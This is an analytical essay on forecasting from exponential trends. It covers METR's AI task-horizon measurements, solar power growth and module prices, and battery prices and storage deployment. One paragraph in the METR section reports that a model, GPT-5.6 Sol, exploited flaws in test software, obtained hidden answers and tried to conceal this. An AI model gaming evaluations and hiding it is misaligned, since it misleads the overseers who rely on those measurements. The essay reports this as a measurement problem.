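So far the faster rates have matched later results better. On 20 November 2026 METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update that uses longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If a working week means 40 hours, the horizon doubled almost three times in the nine months between Opus 4.5 and Astra, or once every 97 days. At 196 days per doubling, it would have reached less than 15 hours. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it gives no sign that the doubling time has kept shrinking since 2024.

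The reason for the change in pace is less certain. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post, links the change to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could expand this training very quickly while it used a small part of their computing budgets. The post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once the training used a large part. If The Information's figure is right, growth had not slowed by November.

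### Too few hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had measured how long humans took on only five of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours. In May 2026, it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

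The uncertainty was already large below that level. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or eleven months of progress at the fastest of the three rates. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. The 14.5 hours that the Rational Optimist Society cites appears to be the uncorrected estimate for Opus 4.6. The correction has little effect on the trend, because a cut of 20 percent is about a third of a doubling and lengthens a doubling time of 89 days by only a few days.

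Cheating was a much bigger problem. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in METR's test software, obtained answers it was not meant to see and tried to conceal what it had done. Its horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores these attempts, and METR considers none of the values reliable. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a wider gap than that between o1 and Opus 4.6, which were released 14 months apart.

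### Success half the time

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, since unreliability has been the main weakness of such systems. The horizon is much shorter under a stricter standard. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Older models had about the same horizon at 80 percent, so Opus 4.5 set its record only at 50 percent.

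In METR's formula, that gap corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.58. The same curve implies 99 percent success at tasks of about seven seconds, but this is not a measured result. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Requiring a higher success rate changes the date of a forecast more than it changes the doubling time. If $\beta$ stays the same from one model to the next, the horizons at every success rate double at the same pace, and METR finds that the 50 and 80 percent trends are very similar. An 80 percent horizon that is one-eleventh as long as the 50 percent horizon is then about three and a half doublings behind it. That is a delay of ten months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or fifteen months if it doubles every 131.

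### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that they involve no interaction with other agents and rarely penalize mistakes. He also says that METR timed a small and biased group of people. METR acknowledges that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges the result as a whole instead of running an automatic check. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends, but the length of tasks that AI could complete differed greatly between areas.

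For its November update, METR also tested models' judgment by asking them to design new AI evaluations. Its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies suggest much shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. The 50 percent horizon on this work is therefore about two hours, compared with a week on METR's test. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes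 at Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster.

Even so, the tasks are getting longer quickly. In March OpenAI's agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks. By October they did better than that on tasks twice as long, so the length they could complete at that success rate had more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds that the length of task completed at an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. Neither result is very secure. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

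### Hours, points and other units

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many AI tests into one score. The highest score achieved rises by a roughly constant number of points a year. The Russian report puts the increase at 14 points a year since late 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and at 16.4 since August 2025 in a version that OpenAI calculates. The task horizon, by contrast, has followed a steep exponential over the same period.

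The two measures are nevertheless consistent. According to Naam, each doubling of the 80 percent horizon corresponded to a gain of about five ECI points among the models METR tested. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year corresponds to 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. Over three years, the index would rise by 42 points and the horizon would grow by a factor of nearly 340.

Tests can show that one model is better than another, but how much better depends on the scale. Relabeling the scale without changing the order of the models can turn a straight-line trend into an exponential one, or the reverse, so neither shape is more correct than the other.

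Changing the scale used to measure progress can even create a singularity. Suppose an AI system with an ECI score of 200 could match people at tasks of any length, so that its time horizon was infinite. If scores rose to 200 at a steady 14 points a year, the horizon would reach infinity at a finite date, with its doubling time shrinking to zero, even though progress measured in points never sped up. So a hyperbolic horizon would not prove that AI was improving itself ever faster. Hours have one advantage over index points, which is that employers pay for them. But they don't add up in the usual way, because METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than as a thousand-hour task.

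A change of pace on a fixed scale is somewhat better evidence of acceleration, and METR reported such a change at Anthropic in November. On the company's own version of the index, models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found most informative.

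Analysts also disagree about the shape of the change. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could show a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change of pace, but thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before fits quite well. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. A single increase in pace would shorten the horizon's doubling time only once.

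### Forecasts that were too low

The best reply to all these doubts is that cautious forecasters have repeatedly been wrong. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), by a forecaster who now works at METR, revisits predictions for 2026 made on 14 January and finds that those about software engineering already seemed much too conservative with ten months of the year left. According to Zvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The horizon, the capabilities index and the success rates in OpenAI's internal work have all risen quickly, and a flaw in METR's tasks can't explain the rise in the index or the success rates.

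The boldest forecasts, however, have overestimated progress. According to Naam, the fast scenario in *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, had AI systems completing tasks that take people months by now. Even on METR's test, the latest reported figure is about a week. So far, people who extended the recent exponential have been more accurate than those who expected it to flatten and those who expected its doubling time to keep shrinking.

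## Solar power

Until this year, extending the recent exponential was a good way to forecast solar power too. Solar statistics describe four quantities. Capacity is the power all installed panels would deliver in full sunlight, and additions are the capacity installed in a year. Generation is the electricity the panels produce. Because of night, clouds and low sun, panels delivered on average only about 12 percent of their capacity in 2025. Prices are usually for the finished panel, called a module, per watt of capacity.

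*Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) reports that solar generation reached 2,778 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, up from 256 in 2015. It grew by an average of 27 percent a year over that decade, and by at least 21 percent every year. The price records in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) start in 1956, when a watt of solar capacity cost 256 dollars, or about 1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost 82 cents.

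| Quantity | Period | Change | Years to double (for prices, to halve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | 2015–2022 | up 5.2-fold | 2.9 |
| Generation | 2022–2025 | up 2.1-fold | 2.8 |
| Share of world electricity | 2015–2025 | from 1.1 to 8.7 percent | 3.3 |
| Module price | 1956–2013 | down 2,330-fold | 5.1 |
| Module price | 1980–2013 | down 10 percent a year | 6.6 |
| Module price | 2015–2024 | down 90 percent | 2.7 |

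The doubling time of solar generation has hardly changed in a decade. "This exponential curve is still intact," Nicolas Fulghum of Ember, the energy think tank that publishes the review, said in April. In PV Tech's *Record-breaking solar generation in 2025 points to ‘structural changes’* (2026), he said that growth usually slows as a technology matures, but that solar's 30 percent growth in 2025 was its fastest in eight years.

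Growth in capacity was already slowing by then. Ember put capacity at 2.9 terawatts (TW) at the end of 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV installations reached 647GW in 2025*. The table works backwards from that total by subtracting the yearly additions counted by the trade body SolarPower Europe, as given in RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). The last row uses a forecast by the research firm BloombergNEF.

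| Year | Additions (gigawatts) | Change in additions | Growth of capacity | Doubling time of capacity (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 452 | +85% | 38% | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 595 | +32% | 36% | 2.2 |
| 2025 | 664 | +12% | 30% | 2.7 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 584 | −11% | 20% | 3.8 |

Counts differ by a few percent. For 2025, Ember counted 647 gigawatts (GW) of additions and BloombergNEF counted 655 GW, while the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) gives a total capacity of about 2.8 TW. These differences don't change the pattern. Additions grew more slowly each year after 2023 and are now shrinking, so capacity takes longer to double.

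Generation lags capacity because panels installed in December produce almost nothing that year. Average capacity over the year is a better guide to output, and according to the table it will be about 24 percent higher in 2026 than in 2025. That would lengthen the doubling time of generation to about 3.2 years. If additions stayed at 584 GW in 2027, growth would fall to about 18 percent, lower than in any year of the past decade.

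### Wright's law

The usual explanation for falling module prices is a learning curve, also known as Wright's law, after an engineer who proposed it in 1936. If $x$ is the number of units that producers have ever made, the cost of a unit is

$$c = c_1 x^{-b}$$

Each doubling of cumulative production $x$ multiplies the cost by $2^{-b}$. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) estimates $b$ at 0.38 for solar modules, so their cost falls by 23 percent with each doubling. Earlier studies found a 20.2 percent drop on average. At 23 percent per doubling, ten doublings cut the cost by 93 percent.

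Wright's law ties cost to production rather than time, but the difference is hard to see while production grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every 2.9 years, the formula predicts that prices fall about 9 percent a year, close to the 10 percent that Farmer and Lafond measured from 1980 to 2013. They mention an earlier comparison in which Wright's law and a simple exponential fall over time forecast about equally well. It is therefore hard to tell from the record whether production makes panels cheaper, or whether panels become cheaper for other reasons and then sell better.

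The two explanations lead to different predictions when growth slows. If the price falls 23 percent with each doubling, lengthening the doubling time from 2.7 to 3.8 years reduces the yearly fall from about 9 percent to less than 7 percent. If the price depended only on time, it would keep falling at the same rate.

Since 2015 prices have fallen much faster than the learning curve implies. Solar generation doubled about three times between 2015 and 2024, which should have cut the price by about 55 percent, but it fell by about 90 percent. Prices probably fell further than production costs, which would explain some of the difference. PV Tech reports that Chinese manufacturers undercut one another until production was unprofitable for many of the leading firms, and their trade association has tried to stop this. Prices below cost can rise again even if manufacturing gets no worse, and module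 prices in Europe were rising in March 2026.

### A loop that runs through buyers

Kurzweil expected solar power to follow his law of accelerating returns. A reader of the economics blog Econlib (2008) objected that computers help people build faster computers, and asked whether solar had a comparable feedback loop. Solar panels do very little to help people design better panels. Solar's feedback loop comes from the market, where lower prices attract more buyers, manufacturers produce more panels to meet demand, and the increased production lowers prices further.

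How strong this loop is depends on how buyers respond. Suppose that yearly sales are proportional to $c^{-\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ (the price elasticity of demand) measures how strongly sales rise when the price falls. Putting Wright's law into this gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x^{b\varepsilon}$$

This is the growth equation $dA/dt = kA^r$ with $r = b\varepsilon$. Growth is exponential only if $b\varepsilon$ equals 1. With $b$ at 0.38, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 2.6, meaning that a 10 percent price cut raises yearly sales by about 32 percent. Growth is hyperbolic if buyers respond more strongly than this, and each doubling takes longer than the last if they respond less.

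The model is crude, since it leaves out subsidies and rising incomes, but it shows that a feedback loop doesn't guarantee acceleration or even a steady doubling time. $\varepsilon$ need not stay at 2.6, and there are reasons to expect it to fall. Farmer and Lafond note that the other costs of a solar plant, such as mounting and wiring, have not fallen as fast as module prices. Once modules make up a quarter of a plant's cost, a 23 percent cut in their price lowers that cost by less than 6 percent.

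Solar electricity also becomes less valuable as panels spread, because they all reach peak output at midday. Walburga Hemetsberger, who heads SolarPower Europe, says that crowded grids, negative prices and curtailment (when operators tell plants to cut their output) are holding back installation in a growing number of markets. Batteries can move some of the midday output to the evening.

### Forecasts that missed on both sides

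Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) point out in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most energy models have underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated their cost. The best-known example comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments. For years its scenarios showed solar additions levelling off soon, but additions kept rising.

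Kurzweil erred in the other direction. In February 2008 he presented the findings of a panel of engineers in Boston. According to Live Science's *Solar Power to Rule in 20 Years, Futurists Say*, he reasoned that solar use was doubling every two years, so it would grow a thousandfold in twenty years and "meet 100 percent of our energy needs". In 2011 he told the journalist Lauren Feeney that solar supplied half a percent of the world's energy. He said it needed eight more doublings, or 16 years, to reach 100 percent, and he added a couple of doublings for rising demand, which made 20 years. In 2016 he said that solar had reached 2 percent, "right on schedule", and was six doublings, or 12 years, from 100 percent (Solar Power World, 2016). *Ray Kurzweil* (Morris, 2016) points out that six doublings from 2 percent make 128 percent.

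On the 2011 schedule, solar should have supplied 64 percent of the world's energy by 2025. It supplied 8.7 percent of the world's electricity that year, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The rest is mostly fuel burned in vehicles, boilers and factories. Solar's share of all energy was therefore a little under 2 percent, roughly where Kurzweil placed it nine years earlier. His starting point was too high, since solar supplied only 1.1 percent of electricity in 2015 and an even smaller share of all energy. His growth rate was also too high. Doubling every two years would have multiplied solar generation by 32 over the next decade, but it rose 11-fold.

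Kurzweil also extended his law from price-performance, or how much a dollar buys, to the amount of solar in use, which depends on buyers, grids and governments as well as on price. He claimed that solar was an information technology, a class in which price-performance doubles every year, but module prices were taking more than six years to halve.

The economist Arnold Kling doubted the forecast at the time, in the Econlib post. He argued that the doubling would stop if nobody found a solar technology that worked at scale and speed up if somebody did, so a doubling time that averaged two years over two decades would take a lot of luck. He was right about that, but he expected large-scale solar to come from engineered organisms, and it came from ordinary panels that got cheaper. Kurzweil was more accurate than most energy models about the direction. He had said that solar might compete with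 fossil fuels within five years, and by Ember's figures, 90 percent of the renewable projects built in 2024 were cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative.

### Forecasts with error bars

Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how far anyone can trust a trend in costs. A common method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the cost and treats each year's deviation as noise that soon disappears. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost in year $t$, then

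$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. As in Roodman's model of the world economy, shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain further into the future.

In the simplest version, with independent shocks of typical size $K$ and a drift estimated from $m$ years of data, the typical error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is

$$K\sqrt{\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}}$$

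The $\tau$ under the root accounts for future shocks, and $\tau^2/m$ for uncertainty about the true drift. With shocks of 15 percent a year and 33 years of data, for example, a forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.2 one year ahead, 1.7 ten years ahead and 2.3 twenty years ahead. A price that falls by 10 percent a year drops about eightfold in twenty years, so the forecast remains useful despite the error.

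Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available then, and comparing them with what happened. They also allowed for correlation between shocks in neighbouring years, which widens the errors. Price trends vary widely between technologies. Coal costs about the same as it did in 1890, after inflation, while nuclear power has become two or three times as expensive. Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 percent chance that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013.

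So far the price has fallen faster than their central trend. A fall of 10 percent a year from 82 cents would give about 21 cents in 2026, but the Rational Optimist Society puts today's modules at 10 cents. The formula predicts an error of roughly this size, a factor of two, over 13 years.

Way and colleagues applied this kind of forecast to solar, wind, batteries and electrolyzers, which split water to make hydrogen. They assumed how much the world would build and then calculated a range of costs. One of their three scenarios, a rapid switch to green energy, would probably save many trillions of dollars compared with staying on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage.

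Their tests give good reason to trust the cost forecasts, but the method can't be used to predict how much solar power the world will build, because it takes that amount as an input. Kurzweil's forecast, the IEA's scenarios and the surprise of 2026 were all about quantity.

### What happened in 2026

In early 2025 BloombergNEF forecast that the world would install 753 GW of solar in 2026. It had lowered the forecast to 649 GW by December 2025, and lowered it again to 584 GW in October 2026 (pv magazine, 2026). The first forecast was 29 percent higher than the latest one.

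China accounts for the whole decline. BloombergNEF expects its additions to drop from 383 GW to 271 and those of all other countries to rise from 272 to 313, according to DonanımHaber's *BloombergNEF, 2026'da güneş enerjisi kurulumlarının düşmesini bekliyor* (2026). Official data show a steeper fall. From January to September, China added 110.8 GW, which pv magazine compares with 240.3 GW in the same months of 2025, a drop of 54 percent. (China counts power after its conversion to alternating current, so its figures come out about a sixth lower than BloombergNEF's.)

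Much of that drop is due to a rush to finish projects in early 2025. New solar projects in China could get long-term fixed prices until the end of May 2025. After that they had to compete in auctions, so developers hurried to finish before the deadline. By Ember's count, they installed 111 GW in May alone, more than any other country adds in most years. China added 71.8 GW in the first half of 2026, compared with 212.2 GW in the first half of 2025. Subtracting these figures from the nine-month totals leaves about 28 GW for July to September 2025 and 39 GW for the same quarter of 2026, a rise of 39 percent.

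The rush doesn't explain everything, however. If developers had only moved projects forward from 2026 to 2025, the average of the two years would still be higher than the 2024 total. BloombergNEF's figures for 2025 and 2026 average 327 GW, the same as SolarPower Europe's figure for 2024, so China's additions have stopped growing even after averaging out the rush.

BloombergNEF's Jenny Chase thinks the Chinese market is close to saturation. Before the slump, she told pv magazine that China could not keep growing at its "historical breakneck pace" and that the world market would probably flatten or shrink as a result. According to pv magazine, GlobalData's analysts instead attribute the dip to "policy shifts in a few large markets", mainly China's new pricing, and not to weaker fundamentals. They also cite US policy changes and a slowdown in Pakistan. In January, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie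 also judged the fundamentals strong and expected the industry to keep growing in 2026, according to PV Tech's *Strong fundamentals, solar baseload and balcony PV will define 2026, says Woodmac* (2026).

China can still use more solar electricity. Solar supplied 11 percent of its electricity in 2025, compared with 25 percent in Chile and 27 percent in Hungary. China's solar generation was 31 percent higher in October 2026 than a year before, according to UA.News' *China’s fossil fuel generation fell by 7.3%* (2026), mostly because of panels that were already in place. But annual installations can stop growing long before a country has all the solar electricity it can use. If a country installs the same amount every year, its solar capacity keeps growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. China's capacity reached 1.33 TW at the end of October, up 16.3 percent in a year according to WAM's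 *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026), so its doubling time is now about 4.6 years.

The effects of policy and saturation are also hard to separate completely. A fixed price protects developers from a glut of midday electricity, while an auction passes at least part of that risk on to them. The change of rules may therefore have exposed developers to a problem that the growth of solar had already created.

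The view that fundamentals are intact seems right about costs and about demand outside China, where additions should grow by 15 percent this year after about 8 percent in 2025. But at 15 percent growth, additions double in five years, not three. Even forecasters who call 2026 a temporary dip don't expect the old pace to return. SolarPower Europe now projects 6.6 TW of capacity by 2030, down from 7.1 TW in last year's forecast, so capacity would double in 4.2 years. In BloombergNEF's forecast of December 2025, additions recover in 2027 and reach 864 GW in 2035. Starting from 655 GW in 2025, annual additions would take 25 years to double at that rate, so total capacity would grow almost linearly.

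### Three and a half doublings

Even at the old pace, solar generation could not have kept growing exponentially for long. Starting from 8.7 percent of world electricity, it would match today's entire supply after about three and a half doublings. That would take about ten years if generation doubles every 2.9 years, or 13 if it doubles every 3.8. Rising demand would add some years to both.

Using solar power to supply all energy, not just electricity, would take up to 2.3 more doublings. The true number is lower because electric cars and heat pumps need much less energy than the engines and boilers they replace. Sunlight sets no practical limit, since Kurzweil's estimate that the Earth receives 10,000 times as much as people need leaves room for another 13 doublings. However, growth also depends on demand for the electricity.

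We can't yet tell from the data where growth will level off. If solar follows an S-curve with a ceiling equal to all of today's electricity, its growth rate would have fallen by only about 9 percent so far, too little to notice among normal yearly swings. If the ceiling were 25 percent, about solar's present share in Chile, the rate should already have fallen by a third. Solar grew 30 percent in 2025, which makes a ceiling that low less likely, although the rush in China contributed to that growth.

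So far solar has mostly grown by meeting new demand. In 2025 it added 636 TWh, while world electricity use rose by 849 TWh. After another year or two of 30 percent growth, solar's yearly increase would exceed the whole rise in demand, and solar would then have to displace existing power plants, which are often already paid off. AI uses too little electricity to change this soon. Fulghum and colleagues cite IEA estimates that all data centres used around 500 TWh in 2025, less than solar added that year, and will use about 950 TWh in 2030. A much larger new source of demand, such as an automated industry that builds more of itself, would let solar add more each year without displacing existing plants.

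Total electricity supply matters more to the argument about general acceleration than solar's share does. In the decade when solar generation grew by 27 percent a year, world electricity demand grew by about 2.7 percent a year, and in 2025 demand grew by 2.8 percent. Solar is the fastest-growing source of electricity in history, but it has changed the mix of sources without making total supply grow noticeably faster.

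## Batteries

People who argue from growth curves treat batteries as both a help to solar power and an exponential trend of their own, with prices that keep halving and installations that keep doubling.

BloombergNEF surveys the price of battery packs (sets of cells with casing and electronics) per kilowatt-hour (kWh) of storage capacity. *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* (McKerracher, 2025) reports that the average fell from $1,474 in 2010 to $108 in 2025, adjusted for inflation. In 2026 it rose 5 percent to $117, according to *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (Joule Post, 2026).

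BloombergNEF also counts stationary storage, the batteries that serve grids and buildings. Additions were 307 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 2025 and are forecast to be 535 GWh in 2026 and 638 GWh in 2027, according to Colthorpe's *Global energy storage deployments will see 45% year-on-year ‘growth surge’ in 2026* (2026). (The 45 percent in the headline doesn't fit these figures, which imply growth of 74 percent in 2026.) Electric vehicles took 1,200 GWh of batteries in 2025, over 70 percent of the world total, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026).

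| Series | Period | Change | Years to double (for prices, to halve) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack price | 2010–2023 | down 90% | 3.9 |
| Pack price | 2023–2025 | down 26% | 4.5 |
| Pack price | 2023–2026 | down 23% | 8 |
| Storage added each year | 2024–2025 | up 46% | 1.8 |
| Storage added each year | 2025–2026 (forecast) | up 74% | 1.2 |
| Storage added each year | 2026–2027 (forecast) | up 19% | 3.9 |
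| Vehicle battery demand | 2020–2023 | up about 4.3-fold | 1.4 |
| Vehicle battery demand | 2023–2025 | up about 60% | 2.9 |

The 46 percent figure is Ember's, taken from PV Tech. The vehicle rows combine the IEA's figure of sevenfold growth since 2020 with its yearly growth rates. The 2024 rate, just over 25 percent, comes from Argus Media's *Global battery demand rises close to 1TWh in 2024*.

Prices now take longer to halve than they did before 2023, and vehicle demand takes about twice as long to double. The doubling time of storage additions shortened in 2026, but only to about its recent average. The IEA finds that storage installations grew more than 20-fold in five years, doubling every 14 months or less.

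Forecasters expect storage growth to slow too. BloombergNEF expects total storage to grow from 747 GWh at the end of 2025 to 11,106 GWh in 2036. Its doubling time would lengthen from 1.3 years now to an average of 3.6 years after 2027. The consultancy InfoLink expects yearly additions to reach almost 1,500 GWh by 2035, according to Down To Earth's *Global energy storage additions to reach 1,500 GWh by 2035*, which would mean doubling every 4.4 years. These forecasts may be too low. In late 2025 BloombergNEF expected additions of only 247 GWh that year, and it has since raised its forecast for 2026 from 459 GWh.

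The two firms seem to disagree about how much AI will add to storage demand. InfoLink expects AI data centres to account for 24 percent of yearly demand by 2035, up from 2 percent. BloombergNEF expects on-site storage at American data centres to peak in 2027 at 8.4 GWh, barely 1 percent of that year's additions. Its figure leaves out other countries, backup batteries and storage that data centres pay for elsewhere, but these omissions probably don't explain the whole difference.

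### Why packs became cheaper

Wright's law is one explanation for falling battery prices, and larger factories also spread their costs over more cells. The IEA (2026) plots pack prices against cumulative production and names economies of scale and better technology as reasons prices fell so quickly in China. As with solar panels, the effect of production is hard to separate from that of time.

A cheaper chemistry also helped lower the average price. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells need no nickel or cobalt, unlike the nickel manganese cobalt (NMC) cells that used to dominate electric cars. In 2025 LFP packs averaged $81 per kWh and NMC packs $128, according to BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025). As buyers switch to LFP, the average price falls even if neither type gets cheaper, but this effect ends once the switch is complete.

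Higher energy density, the energy stored per kilogram, also lowers the price, because each kWh needs less foil, casing and other material. But much of the recent saving came from the move from NMC to LFP cells, which store less energy per kilogram and so make the battery heavier.

The last cause of falling prices is overcapacity. McKerracher estimates that China made 557 GWh of cells for stationary storage in 2025, more than double what the world was then expected to install. Storage packs became 45 percent cheaper that year. "Cut-throat competition is making batteries cheaper every year," said Evelina Stoikou, who leads BloombergNEF's battery research. In 2026, storage packs became 23 percent more expensive. Installations that year are expected to reach 535 GWh, nearly as much as China's 2025 output, so much of the glut has probably gone. McKerracher says that squeezed profits explain only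 part of the fall in pack prices and that the industry also became more efficient. Storage packs still cost about a third less in 2026 than in 2024, which is consistent with his view.

Cheaper battery packs, like cheaper solar modules, lower the total cost less as other costs make up more of it. Energy-Storage.News' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025) reports that a complete battery storage system cost 117 dollars per kWh in 2025. The pack made up about 60 percent of that, so halving its price would cut the system's price by only about 30 percent.

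### The cost of materials

Getting better at making batteries doesn't make lithium any more abundant. If the materials in a pack cost $m$ per kWh and only the rest of the price follows the learning curve, the price is

$$p = m + c_1 x^{-b}$$

As cumulative production $x$ grows, the price levels off toward $m$. Suppose a pack costs 1,000 dollars, of which materials account for 30, and everything else halves in cost every four years. After eight years the pack costs 273 dollars, compared with 250 if the whole price had halved twice, and the two curves still look similar on a logarithmic chart. After 24 years it costs 45 dollars instead of 16, and it never drops below 30. Such a floor is hard to detect in early price data, just as the ceiling of an S-curve is hard to detect in early growth data.

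An LFP battery needs about 0.6 kilograms of lithium carbonate per kWh, which costs about 6 dollars at the 2025 price of around 10 dollars a kilogram. If pack prices kept halving every four years from 117 dollars per kWh, a pack would cost about 7 dollars per kWh in 2042, leaving almost nothing for the other materials, the factory and the workers.

The minimum cost of a battery also changes with the price of its materials. In late 2022 lithium carbonate sold for about 80 dollars a kilogram in China, which put the lithium in an LFP battery at nearly 50 dollars per kWh. Average pack prices rose that year for the first time since BloombergNEF's survey began. LFP cells, which also need lithium, cost 27 percent more than in 2021, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Lithium battery pack prices go up for first time*. BloombergNEF expected pack prices to average 152 dollars per kWh in 2023, since new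 mines take time to open. The average was 139 dollars that year and 115 the year after, according to Energy-Storage.News' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025).

So the trend resumed, and the industry became less dependent on some metals. Cobalt prices rose by 124 percent between January and October 2025, according to electrive's *Bloomberg study claims battery prices will continue to fall at slower rate* (2025), but packs still got cheaper because more of them contained no cobalt. BloombergNEF's forecast of 105 dollars for 2026 was too low because demand for storage in China exceeded expectations, LFP cells ran short and their materials became more expensive. Rapid deployment can thus raise prices for a while, although Wright's law suggests it should lower them.

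Besides materials, tax changes contributed to the price increase in 2026, as China cut tax rebates on exports and introduced a consumption tax. Tariffs and the cost of local production raised North American prices by 16 percent, while European prices fell by 4 percent. Colthorpe reports that lithium prices had risen tenfold since October 2025, but this is hard to believe. A tenfold rise from 10 dollars a kilogram would add more than 50 dollars per kWh, and LFP pack prices rose by only about 7 dollars per kWh. Long-term contracts could delay some of the increase, but they are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

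In *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* (Kothari, 2026), Stoikou says that price rises like this are typical of a maturing industry and seldom alter the five- or ten-year trend. The trend's recovery after 2022 supports her view, though she expects a slower decline from here. Semafor's *Battery storage prices drop to record low, report finds* (2026) cites a BloombergNEF forecast that battery storage costs could fall by 25 percent by 2035. At that pace, they would take about 24 years to halve.

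Manufacturers can lower the minimum cost of a battery by changing materials. Sodium is much more abundant than lithium, and Chinese factories now sell sodium-ion cells. These cost $80 per kWh in 2026, compared with $58 for LFP cells, so for now they don't make batteries cheaper, but they do limit how far a lithium shortage can raise prices.

### More batteries, not much lighter ones

The world deployed six times as much lithium-ion battery capacity in 2025 as in 2020, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). That is a doubling every 23 months. Energy density has grown far more slowly. Sony's first commercial lithium-ion cells, introduced in 1991, stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram, and the best mass-produced cells now store around 300, which is a doubling about every 18 years.

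Chemistry explains the difference. A gram of lithium iron phosphate (LFP) can hold at most 0.17 ampere-hours of charge, and a gram of graphite, which usually forms the opposite electrode, can hold 0.37. Storing one ampere-hour therefore takes at least 8.6 grams of the two together, which at the cell's 3.2 volts gives a limit of roughly 370 watt-hours per kilogram. Real LFP cells reach about half of that because they also contain foil, liquid and a case, so even a perfect LFP cell would store only about twice as much energy per kilogram as today's. Other chemistries have higher limits, and BloombergNEF lists lithium metal electrodes among the technologies it expects to matter. Deployment doesn't depend on these limits, since a company can double its output by building a second factory for the same cell.

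### More than in all earlier history

The world installed more battery storage in 2024 and 2025 than in all earlier years combined, as the Rational Optimist Society writes. Of the 747 GWh in place at the end of 2025, 307 GWh were installed that year and, by Ember's count, about 171 GWh in 2024. That leaves about 270 GWh for all earlier years.

The same is true of anything that doubles in less than two years, so it does not by itself show a break with the past. The table shows a stock that starts at 1 and doubles exactly every two years.

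| Year | Stock | Added in the last two years | Everything before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

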